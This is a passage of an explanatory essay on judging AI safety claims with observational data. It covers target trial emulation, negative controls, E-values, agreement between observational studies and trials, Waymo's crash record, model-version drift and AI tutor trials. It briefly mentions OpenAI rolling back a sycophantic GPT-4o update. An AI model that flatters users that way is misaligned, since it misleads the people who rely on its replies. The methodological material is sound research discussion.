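Medical researchers learned about these errors from studies of hormone therapy for women after menopause. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Stampfer, Colditz and colleagues, 1991) followed 48,470 women in the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses. After adjustment for age and other risk factors, women taking estrogen had 0.56 times the risk of major coronary disease of women who had never taken it (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80). Other studies found similar results. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis that pooled them put the relative risk at 0.66 for estrogen combined with progestin, a second hormone. Hormone prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

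The Women's Health Initiative then randomized 16,608 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24, meaning that heart disease occurred in the therapy group at 1.24 times the rate in the placebo group. The confidence interval, adjusted for repeated looks at the data, ran from 0.97 to 1.60. That is weak evidence of harm over the whole trial, but it rules out the large benefit found in the observational studies. In the first year, the hazard ratio was 1.81 (1.09 to 3.01).

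*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) treated the Nurses' Health Study as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who were starting combined hormone therapy with eligible women who weren't. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 for the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18), so the protection that had appeared in the same data almost vanished. This suggests that the apparent protection didn't arise simply because the nurses who took hormones were healthier or richer, as many people would guess.

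The earlier comparison of current users had largely missed the risky first years, because it followed only users who were still healthy, which excluded women who had a heart attack soon after starting. Age at starting also seems to have mattered. The hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Women in the randomized trial averaged 63, so many were well past the menopause. Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the remaining disagreement between the two studies.

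The reanalysis strongly supports asking the right question of observational data, but it gives less reason to trust the answer. The researchers knew the trial's result before they designed the reanalysis, and their estimate for the first two years is also compatible with a slight benefit. In 1991, the reanalysis might have led doctors to doubt that hormones protect the heart, but it wouldn't have shown that they do harm.

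### What nobody measured

Weighting can balance only the characteristics that researchers have recorded. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do, because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. The criticism is fair, although Hernán and Robins also write that emulating random assignment is impossible without enough information on confounders. They add that confounding may be especially serious when the comparison is with no treatment. Comparing people who start using an AI companion with people who start using a general-purpose chatbot might therefore reduce confounding, but it wouldn't show whether using a companion is worse than using neither.

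In the invented panel, a woman whose relationship ended after her last survey is indistinguishable from other women with the same earlier scores. If 15% of starters and 5% of non-starters have just had a breakup, and a breakup adds 12 points to loneliness six months later, starters will be 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points lonelier on average than non-starters, even if the companion has no effect.

The best evidence on whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first is a 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). It surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and people who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated. But the second link appeared only with a single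 question about emotional isolation. Low scores on a broader measure of social connection also predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict lower scores.

Loneliness in August can't have caused chatbot use in April, but a slowly worsening depression could have caused both. The study also differs from a target trial because it mixes new chatbot users with long-time users. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that breakups tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use. This is some evidence against breakups as the hidden cause, though surveys four months apart could miss people who turn to a chatbot for a few weeks. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The results also fit reverse causation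 better than they fit harm.

### Looking for hidden confounding

Researchers can't prove that they have adjusted for every confounder, but they can run tests that a badly confounded study would probably fail. One such test uses a negative control outcome, which the treatment can't affect but the same confounders can. Hernán and Robins suggest pneumonia for the hormone study. If women who start hormones seem to get less pneumonia, they were probably healthier to begin with.

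In the loneliness study, the researchers could use loneliness before people started using the companion as a negative control outcome. They would match people who started in May with non-starters on their answers up to March, then compare the two groups' April scores. Starting in May can't have changed those scores, so if the starters had already become lonelier than the non-starters, the matching has failed and the six-month estimate is suspect. For a negative control treatment, the researchers could study people who started using something that appeals to lonely people but shouldn't affect loneliness much, perhaps a puzzle app. If it also seemed to make people lonelier, the researchers should attribute the difference to the kind of person who downloads such apps.

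Hernán and Robins also suggest emulating the reversed trial, in which users either stop or continue. If starting hormones and stopping them both seem to lower the risk of heart disease, at least one of the emulations has probably failed. This check is less decisive for AI companions, because a person might become lonelier when a companion displaces her friends and lonelier again when she loses it.

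Sensitivity analysis replaces "there may be unmeasured confounding" with a number. The breakup example used the simplest formula:

bias = (share of starters with the hidden factor − share of non-starters with it) × effect of the factor on the outcome

If a researcher finds that starters are 2 points lonelier, breakups would have to be about 17 percentage points more common among starters, even after adjustment for everything in the surveys, to explain the whole difference. Readers can judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

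A company that makes a safety claim should run the calculation in the other direction, because a hidden factor can also mask harm. Suppose its margin is a 1-point increase in loneliness, and its study estimates an increase of 0.2 points with an upper limit of 0.6, so it appears to pass. If starters were 5 percentage points more likely to have just begun therapy, and therapy lowers loneliness by 10 points, the true increase would be 0.5 points higher than the estimate. The corrected upper limit would be 1.1, and the study would fail. Along with the confidence interval, the company should report how small a hidden factor could be and still overturn its claim.

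### Few emulations of AI systems exist

Explicit target trial emulations of a deployed AI system are hard to find. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends them for hospital software and points out that the protocol has to include both the model and the action that follows an alert, such as moving a patient to intensive care. So far, researchers have more often used AI to carry out emulations, as when Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From study design to executable code*, used language models to automate them.

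The closest study of companions is *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" (Replika is a popular companion app) and collected their posts from a year before to a year after their first post in a Replika forum. It matched them by earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress with users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. The Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to that of the matched groups.

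The matching was thorough, but a first post about Replika is the wrong starting point for studying the effects of starting the app, because it may come months after first use. Someone who tried the app, felt worse and left may never have written "my Replika". Some people may have first posted because something had gone wrong. The data begin in January 2023, and in February Replika removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. Joining a forum about companionship may also lead people to write more about loneliness without feeling lonelier. The result justifies a better study, but it doesn't establish that Replika harms people who start using it.

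Readers could spot such problems more easily if researchers published both columns of the protocol. In 2025, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, published the TARGET statement, a checklist of 21 items for doing so. Eighteen experts drew it up at a three-day meeting, and 108 people tested drafts. The main requests to authors are these:

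- Identify the study as observational in the abstract, and avoid phrases like "emulated trial" that could make readers think someone randomized the participants.
- Describe each part of the target trial next to the way the data represent it, including any mismatch.
- List the assumptions, above all that no unmeasured confounding remains, and justify the choice of variables for adjustment.
- Report how many people the researchers assessed, included and placed in each group, how long they followed them, and how much data is missing.
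- Give both absolute and relative effects with their precision, and the results of every sensitivity analysis.

Authors should also report any registration of the study, their funding and conflicts of interest, and whether others can get the data and code. Cashin and colleagues stress that the checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure quality. A company could complete all 21 items for a badly confounded study, though it would have to write down the assumption that makes its claim doubtful.

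### Outages, bans and retired models

Sometimes an event outside users' control, such as an outage, changes who can use an AI system. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It can avoid the problem that lonely people choose to use chatbots, because users don't choose when an outage happens. Researchers still need a comparison that shows what would have happened without the event.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how access to ChatGPT affects small investors. It compared trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. The same design could test whether calls to crisis lines rise when a chatbot goes down. But more calls might only mean that people were calling instead of typing to the chatbot, and an outage of a few hours can't reveal anything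 about the effects of six months of use.

National bans last longer. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other countries when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. As a negative control, it repeated the comparison for a week in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It measured work on the coding site GitHub, not well-being. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) used ChatGPT's release to compare courses in which students could easily hand their work to AI with courses in which they couldn't. Longer studies like these leave more time for other things to change. Instructors rewrote their rules and grading after the release, so later differences partly reflect those changes.

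*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind that concerns distress. It listed 30 times a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion, and analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them, from 90 days before to 14 days after. It projected the earlier trend forward, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for other events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut off the features that sustained the relationship, or when the company did little to help users through it.

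The rise probably reflects some real distress, but its size is uncertain. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it. This left out changes that upset nobody, making the average response look worse. The people posting may also have changed, since angry users are more likely than contented ones to post after a disruption. Software that looks for suicidal language might also misread protests such as *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a user's plea that became the title of a 2026 study of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

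GPT-4o's removal shows how hard it can be to find a comparison group. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after a backlash, and retired it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The first change was abrupt, but it affected ChatGPT users everywhere at once. Between the restoration and the retirement, only paying users had GPT-4o, and people who pay to keep a model are probably the most attached to it. Users knew about the retirement in advance, so some may have grieved or switched to another service before it happened. A researcher with usage logs could compare heavy users of GPT-4o with equally heavy users of other models, before and after each removal, but the two groups may already have been changing in different ways.

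An age limit offers a cleaner comparison. In October 2025, the companion service Character.AI announced that minors would lose open-ended chat the following month (recounted by Do and colleagues). People just under 18 lost access while people just over 18 kept it, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Economists call a comparison at such a cut-off a regression discontinuity. The comparison would fail if many teenagers lied about their age, and moving to a rival app would dilute the effect. It can measure only short-term effects, because users a month short of 18 regain access a month later. Like the other removals, it would measure the effect of losing a companion, not of never having had one.

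## How often observational estimates agree with experiments

One way to judge how far to trust observational studies is to compare their results with those of randomized experiments on the same question. Medical researchers and advertising platforms have both done this on a large scale, with very different results.

### Emulated and real trials in medicine

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies in which researchers tried to reproduce specific randomized trials by following their protocols in existing data. The studies contained 106 pairs, each an emulation and the trial it copied. Every result was a ratio, such as the risk of a stroke on one drug divided by the risk on another.

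The correlation between the trобials' results and those of their emulations was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.69). With a correlation of 1, a straight-line formula could predict each trial's result exactly from its emulation, while with a correlation of 0 such a formula would be useless. The emulations account for about a third of the variation in trial results (0.58 squared).

A correlation can't reveal a constant bias, because it would still be perfect if every emulation doubled the true ratio. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a ratio of ratios, the emulation's result divided by the trial's. If a trial finds that a drug multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.80 and the emulation finds 0.88, the ratio of ratios is 1.10. The average across all pairs was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), so the emulations were not consistently too high or too low.

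Agreement on average does not make any single emulation reliable, because one that doubles the true ratio and one that halves it cancel out in the average. In 18 of the 106 pairs, the ratio of ratios was below 0.70 or above 1.43. A company's emulation with a ratio of ratios of 0.70 would find no effect for a chatbot that raised some harm by 43%.

Sampling error in both studies of a pair explains some of these gaps. But the results of 22 pairs differed by more than chance would usually allow, and chance alone would produce only about five such pairs. The emulation and the trial agreed on statistical significance in only half of the pairs.

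Agreement was better in the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial most closely. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.83 in these pairs. Eight pairs differed by more than chance would usually explain, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

The errors can also lean toward making a treatment look safe. In the nine pairs that measured blood clots in the veins, the average ratio of ratios was 0.76 (0.58 to 1.00). With a bias of that size, a drug that raised the risk of clots by 20% would appear to lower it by 9%.

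All these researchers emulated trials whose results were already public, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, so hindsight may have improved the agreement. Wang and colleagues cite an older review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came before the trial. Those studies substantially overstated the benefits of treatment, with a ratio of ratios for mortality of 1.31. Not all of them were designed as emulations, but a company studying a new chatbot also has no trial result to check its estimate against.

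The review also offers little evidence about products like chatbots. The treatment was a drug in 93% of the pairs and surgery or a medical device in the rest. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational programmes because they are complex, depend on context and are hard to standardize, all of which is also true of conversations with a chatbot.

### Why some emulations disagree with their trials

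The team behind an earlier project, RCT-DUPLICATE, chose 32 trials that looked feasible to emulate with American insurance claims. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025) note in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* that the team registered every protocol before the analysis. The correlation between the emulation and trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 closest emulations and 0.53 for the others, although the team defined closeness only afterwards.

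Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 29 of these pairs. They used a measure that equals 1 when the pairs differ no more than chance would predict. It started at 1.90 and fell to 1.003 once they accounted for three differences in design:

- Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record which drugs a patient gets.
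- Some trials made participants stop an existing drug on entry, so their results mixed the effect of starting one drug with the effect of stopping another.
- Some drugs work slowly, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking them too soon to feel the effect.

On this account, many emulations disagreed with their trials because they answered a slightly different question, not because of confounding. That would be good news, since researchers can see differences in design but not unmeasured confounders. But Heyard and colleagues chose this combination of three factors from 1,024 possibilities, using only 29 pairs, and call their analysis exploratory. In the larger set collected by Wang and colleagues, a similar model explained only about 10% of the variation, and stopping an existing drug made no difference. Differences in design clearly matter, but they probably don't explain nearly all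 the disagreement.

Studies of chatbots can have the same mismatches. Someone who starts using a companion chatbot may stop seeing a therapist in the same month. If the harm takes six months to develop and most users quit after three weeks, a study of ordinary users will miss harm that a trial would find if its participants kept using the chatbot.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

Advertising provides a harsher test. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.4 million users. Facebook had randomly kept some users from seeing an advertiser's campaign, which gave an unbiased estimate of its effect. The researchers then made a second estimate without this control group. Among users eligible for the campaign, they compared those who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, and adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics,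 including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of what each user would do.

They tried two methods of adjustment. One groups people who had similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. The better method, double machine learning, also predicts who will buy and combines the two predictions. The table shows the median lift, the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the ad.

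| Type of action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by predicted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was the better method, but about three-quarters of its estimates of advertising effects differed significantly from the experimental results. For late actions such as buying, the median error was 57 percentage points. An advertiser relying on the method would typically think its ads were almost five times as good at producing sales as they really were. Its estimates were closer to the truth than a raw comparison about four times in five, though they usually still had a large bias.

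The adjustment failed because Facebook's software chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond. Advertisers compete for each ad space in an automatic auction, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook keeps updating that prediction, whereas most of the characteristics the researchers had dated from the Sunday before the campaign began.

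Suppose two women look identical in Sunday's data, and on Wednesday one of them starts shopping for running shoes. She is now more likely to see a shoe ad and more likely to buy shoes. In a hypothetical campaign that has no effect, 20% of the people who see the ad are already shopping for shoes, compared with 5% of those who don't see it. If 10% of shoppers buy and 1% of everyone else does, then 2.8% of the people who see the ad buy shoes, compared with 1.45% of those who don't, and the ad would appear to raise sales by 93%.

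Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies in the data rather than the statistical model. To fix it, a platform would have to record the information available to its software at each of billions of auctions, which would be expensive. They cite Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads, kept those records, and obtained an estimate that matched an experimental result.

### Which setting chatbots resemble

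How often observational estimates agree with experiments depends on who or what decides a person's exposure. In 75 of the 106 medical pairs, the emulation compared a drug with the same alternative drug as the trial did, or a similar one. People on either drug needed treatment, and medical records contain many of the reasons a doctor chose one over the other. The closest equivalent in AI would be a hospital group whose clinics use two different AI scribes because they signed contracts in different years. An emulation comparing those scribes might work well.

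Comparing people who use a companion chatbot with people who don't is harder, because people choose whether to use one, often for reasons that no database records, such as a breakup or a sleepless week.

Comparing different chatbot replies is most like the Facebook problem, because software picks the reply using detailed information about the user. Suppose a company sends conversations that show signs of distress to a more cautious model. People who talk to that model will end up in worse shape than other users, even if it helps them, just as people who see shoe ads buy more shoes even if the ads do nothing. The bias could also hide harm if a company gives its most engaging model to users who seem happy.

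The Facebook results are therefore a better guide than the medical ones for most questions about general-purpose chatbots. Chatbot companies have one advantage over advertising platforms because they can save the whole conversation the model used to write its reply. But each conversation is close to unique, so researchers will struggle to find a similar one that got a different reply.

### Using the model's own randomness

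*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a way around this. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message could have received a different reply. The method treats each reply as a small experiment on one person. To use it, a company must also record a reply that the user could have received but didn't, and how likely that reply was compared with the one the user saw.

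In an invented example, a company wants to know whether warm replies increase distress. It has data on 10,000 chats about homework and 10,000 about personal problems. The model writes a warm reply in 20% of the homework chats and 80% of the personal ones. The next day, 1% of the homework users and 10% of the others show signs of distress, whether or not the reply was warm, so warmth has no effect.

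For each message, the model wrote two drafts and the software flipped a coin to decide which one to send. The company kept only the chats in which one draft was warm and the other plain.

| Chats compared | Distress after a warm reply | Distress after a plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 820 of 10,000 (8.2%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |
| Chats with one warm and one plain draft | 176 of 3,200 (5.5%) | 176 of 3,200 (5.5%) |

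In the first row, warm replies seem to nearly triple distress because the model wrote most of them to people with personal problems. The difference disappears in the second row, where a coin flip alone determined which kind of reply each person received. This makes the two groups alike even in ways the company never measured, so it can compare them without knowing which chats were about homework.

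If one draft was more likely to be sent than the other, the company corrects for that with inverse probability weighting, so someone whose reply had a 20% chance of being sent counts as 5 people.

An analyst can generate the alternative reply after the live conversation, for a sample of chats. Some AI services can report the probability of a reply. If the probabilities aren't available, the analyst can rerun the saved message and count how often each kind of reply appears. For example, if the user got a warm reply and it takes 25 reruns to produce five warm ones, the weight is 25/5 = 5. This works only if the company has kept the same model, instructions and settings, so it is no longer possible once a retired model is deleted. The analyst can test whether the reruns match the original conditions. Among chats where 30% of the reruns are warm, about 30% of the original replies should have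 been warm too.

Athey and colleagues demonstrate the method on a constructed example, so nobody yet knows how it would perform on a real chatbot. Its estimates are also narrower than most safety claims require. Warm replies may be longer or more flattering than plain ones, and the method measures the combined effect of these differences as they occur in the model's replies, not the effect of warmth alone. That is useful to a company deciding whether to make its model warmer. The method also can't compare using a chatbot with not using one.

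The method has two further limits when studying serious harm. The effect of one reply may be tiny even if thousands of similar replies over several months are dangerous, and a person who gets a plain reply today will probably get many warm ones later. The method also depends on the model sometimes replying differently. If it almost always responds to suicidal messages in the same way, those chats contain hardly any randomness. Athey and colleagues recommend leaving such cases out, which would give the company little evidence about the conversations that worry people most.

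### Effects too large to be bias

Sometimes an observed effect is so large that no plausible bias could explain it, as Paul Glasziou and colleagues argued about medical treatments in 2007. Before insulin, children with type 1 diabetes almost always died, usually within a few years. Doctors didn't need a randomized trial to see that insulin kept them alive. Glasziou and colleagues suggested that when a treatment changes the rate of an outcome more than tenfold, the effect is very likely real, even if confounding has exaggerated it.

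A measure called the E-value shows why size helps. It gives the strength that a hidden factor would need in order to explain away an observed ratio completely:

E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1))

To fully account for a risk ratio of 10, a hidden factor would have to be about 19.5 times as common in one group as in the other and also multiply the risk by about 19.5. Few factors are that strong, and researchers would usually know about one that was. For a ratio of 1.1, both figures drop to about 1.4. A hidden factor of that strength is easy to imagine in the invented companion study, where lonely people were four times as likely as others to start using the chatbot.

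Yang and colleagues accept a similar but narrow exception. They would let observational data serve as the main evidence when a trial is impossible or unethical, the usual course of the disease is well known, and the effect is too large for bias or natural variation to explain. When a trial is feasible and ethical, they want the main evidence to come from the randomized comparison.

### Waymo's crash record

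Driverless taxis are the best candidate for this exception among AI systems. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

These reductions correspond to ratios of about 5.6 for all injury crashes and 19 for serious ones. Only the second passes the tenfold test, and Waymo's figures imply that it is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if the figure for human drivers were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%, and the lower end corresponds to a ratio of less than 7.

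The size of the benefit Waymo reports in each city depends mainly on its human benchmark. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports and estimates of miles driven. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most.

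Waymo's correction for crashes that human drivers never report is contestable. Based on a national estimate, Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes, and it raises the human rate to match. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction from 82% to 74%. That is a substantial change, but Waymo's rate would still be far lower. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

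Critics also point out that Waymo's taxis sometimes drive with nobody inside to get hurt. This can't explain the results for people outside the car. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 reported compared with 169 expected.

The count of serious crashes is less reliable. Waymo classifies them from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. If three serious crashes were missed, the benefit would be about 90% instead of 95%.

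A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the institute's comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three for Waymo to crash as often as people do.

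The comparison with the average human driver is a bigger limitation than the data. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, but someone who takes a Waymo might otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi with a sober professional driver. A city deciding whether to allow more driverless taxis needs to compare them with the trips they would replace.

The evidence is strong enough to support the claim that Waymo's cars cause no more injury crashes per mile than average human drivers in these cities, even though the ratio for all injuries is below ten. Several of the likely biases have a known size, and none of these is close to large enough to overturn that claim. The evidence does not establish that the true reduction is 82% or 95%, or that the cars are safer than careful professional drivers. It is also too limited to show much about deaths alone, since even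 a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

A relatively small experiment could also confirm an effect this large. A ride-hailing service that offers both driverless and human-driven cars could randomly assign willing passengers to one or the other. If the injury rates are close to the rates Waymo reports, about five million miles in each group would probably be enough to show a difference, and the human drivers in the comparison would be professionals.

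Few claims about chatbots could qualify for the same exception. Crashes happen at a definite moment, and their usual rate is fairly well known, whereas loneliness and distress develop slowly and have many causes. The exception also requires a large difference, but a company that calls an update safe is usually claiming almost no difference. A hidden factor with a strength of only 1.4 could make a 10% rise in severe distress look like no change.

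## When a valid result stops applying

A study can measure a product's effect correctly and still be a poor guide to the same product a year later. Drug trial results stay valid for a long time because a pill's formula stays the same for decades. But an AI company may replace its model within months, users find new uses for it, and the product can spread until almost everyone uses it.

### New versions

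OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model at least four times between late March and August 2025, counting the rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A six-month trial that began that March would have tested a mixture of all these models. Even short trials have this problem. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a nine-week trial of Gemini as a maths tutor in late 2025. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google allowed the change because an ordinary classroom would also get the latest version. That is reasonable, but it makes the result an average over two models, weighted towards the one Google had already replaced.

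Paskov and colleagues point out that if an AI service changes for everyone in a study at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing service. A change that reaches only some participants can make the comparison unfair, and researchers may not know it happened. While planning a study, one expert interviewed for the paper noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. The team could no longer get the earlier snapshot.

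A company can extend a result to a new version by running an A/B test against the old one and adding the two effects, but this also increases the uncertainty. Suppose a company claims that its current chatbot causes at most 1 more case of severe distress per 10,000 users than version 1 did. It tests each update against the previous version, with five million users in each group, and every test shows an increase of 0.2 cases per 10,000, with a standard error of 0.2. After k updates, the estimated total increase is 0.2 × k, with a standard error of 0.2 × √k.

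| Current version | Estimated increase over version 1, per 10,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.19 to +0.59 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.15 to +0.95 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.08 to +1.28 |

Every update passes its own test, but by version 4 those tests no longer support the claim about version 1. As long as the company can still run version 1, it could renew the claim with a new holdback that compares the two versions directly. With five million users on each and the same estimate of 0.6, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.99, just inside the tolerance.

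An argument that takes less work is that an update doesn't change what caused the effect. If a trial found no rise in distress, a version that is only better at arithmetic probably won't cause one, but a version that remembers every past conversation might. Companies could easily abuse this argument, because they rarely know what caused an effect.

Researchers can also run trials faster or keep them open to new systems. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and added new AI tutors as they became available. Such a study should compare students using each new tutor with others recruited in the same period, since later recruits may differ from earlier ones. Faster trials can produce weaker evidence, though. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports quick, teacher-led trials of an AI science tutor for British teenagers.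 The tutor raised test scores by 0.33 standard deviations, but 33% of the control group and 28% of the tutored group never took the final test.

A safety claim should name the versions people used, the dates, and any change to the features or instructions around the model. It should expire when the accumulated upper limit exceeds the margin, as at version 4, or when the company makes an untested change to something that could plausibly have produced the original result.

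### New users and new uses

Suppose the warmer chatbot update causes 3 extra cases of distress per 10,000 people who ask it for personal advice, and none among people who use it for work. In the company's experiment, 20% of users came for advice, so the average increase was 0.6 per 10,000, within the tolerance of 1. A year later, 40% of users come for advice. The company can reweight its old results to match:

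effect in the new population = sum over groups of (share of the new population × effect in that group)

This gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the update no longer passes. The calculation assumes the effect within each group has stayed the same. It would be wrong if the people who started asking for advice in the second year were more fragile than those who started in the first.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise when a group that was rare in the study is now common among users. If teenagers were 1% of an experiment and are 20% of today's users, each teenager in the data has to count as 20 people. If outcomes vary about as much among teenagers as among adults, reweighting makes the confidence interval more than twice as wide.

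Reweighting the study's data cannot account for a use that the study never contained. Suppose 20% of users still come for advice, but 10% have switched from work to hours of nightly romantic role-play, which nobody did during the experiment. The average increase per 10,000 users is now 0.6 + 0.1 × x, where x is the unknown increase per 10,000 among the role-players. The update stays within the tolerance only if x is at most 4, and the old data can't be used to estimate x. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging. Users later adopt the agent for moving old code to new systems, and more data on debugging would not reveal its effect on that work. They add that people's habits change even when their tasks don't. Some people get better at prompting, and others have one bad experience and never come back, even after the model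 improves.

A company can at least report how much of today's use its study left out, and how harmful that use would have to be to make the claim false. If role-play grew to 20% of use, the limit on x would fall from 4 to 2. The claim should expire once the company no longer has good reason to believe the harm is below the limit.

### AI tutors in three places

Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show how far results can differ between settings. Google ran one trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. The teachers planned these lessons, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

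*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Randomly chosen year groups used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The students seldom used Khanmigo. The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

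An analyst could have predicted the Tennessee result from Google's result in Sierra Leone, but only by luck. In Sierra Leone, students gained 0.195 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of initial skill, so a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The students in Tennessee were in remedial sessions because they were behind, so reweighting the Sierra Leone result towards weaker students could have given almost exactly the right answer. But "below average" means something different in the two places, and the small effect in Tennessee seems to have had another cause: students didn't ask the tutor for help. In Sierra Leone, the teacher built the lesson around the tutor.

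The third trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found harm. It randomized 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to either add a study assistant to their course websites or go without one. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

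Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts the result because only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to drop an average student below 99% of the class. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that grades were lower even for students who had access and did not use it. Perhaps instructors with the assistant taught differently. But final grades also depend on how strictly each instructor marks, and with 30 instructors, a few strict ones in the group with the assistant could produce much of the gap. Bartanen's scepticism seems right, but the trial doesn't support calling the assistant harmless either.

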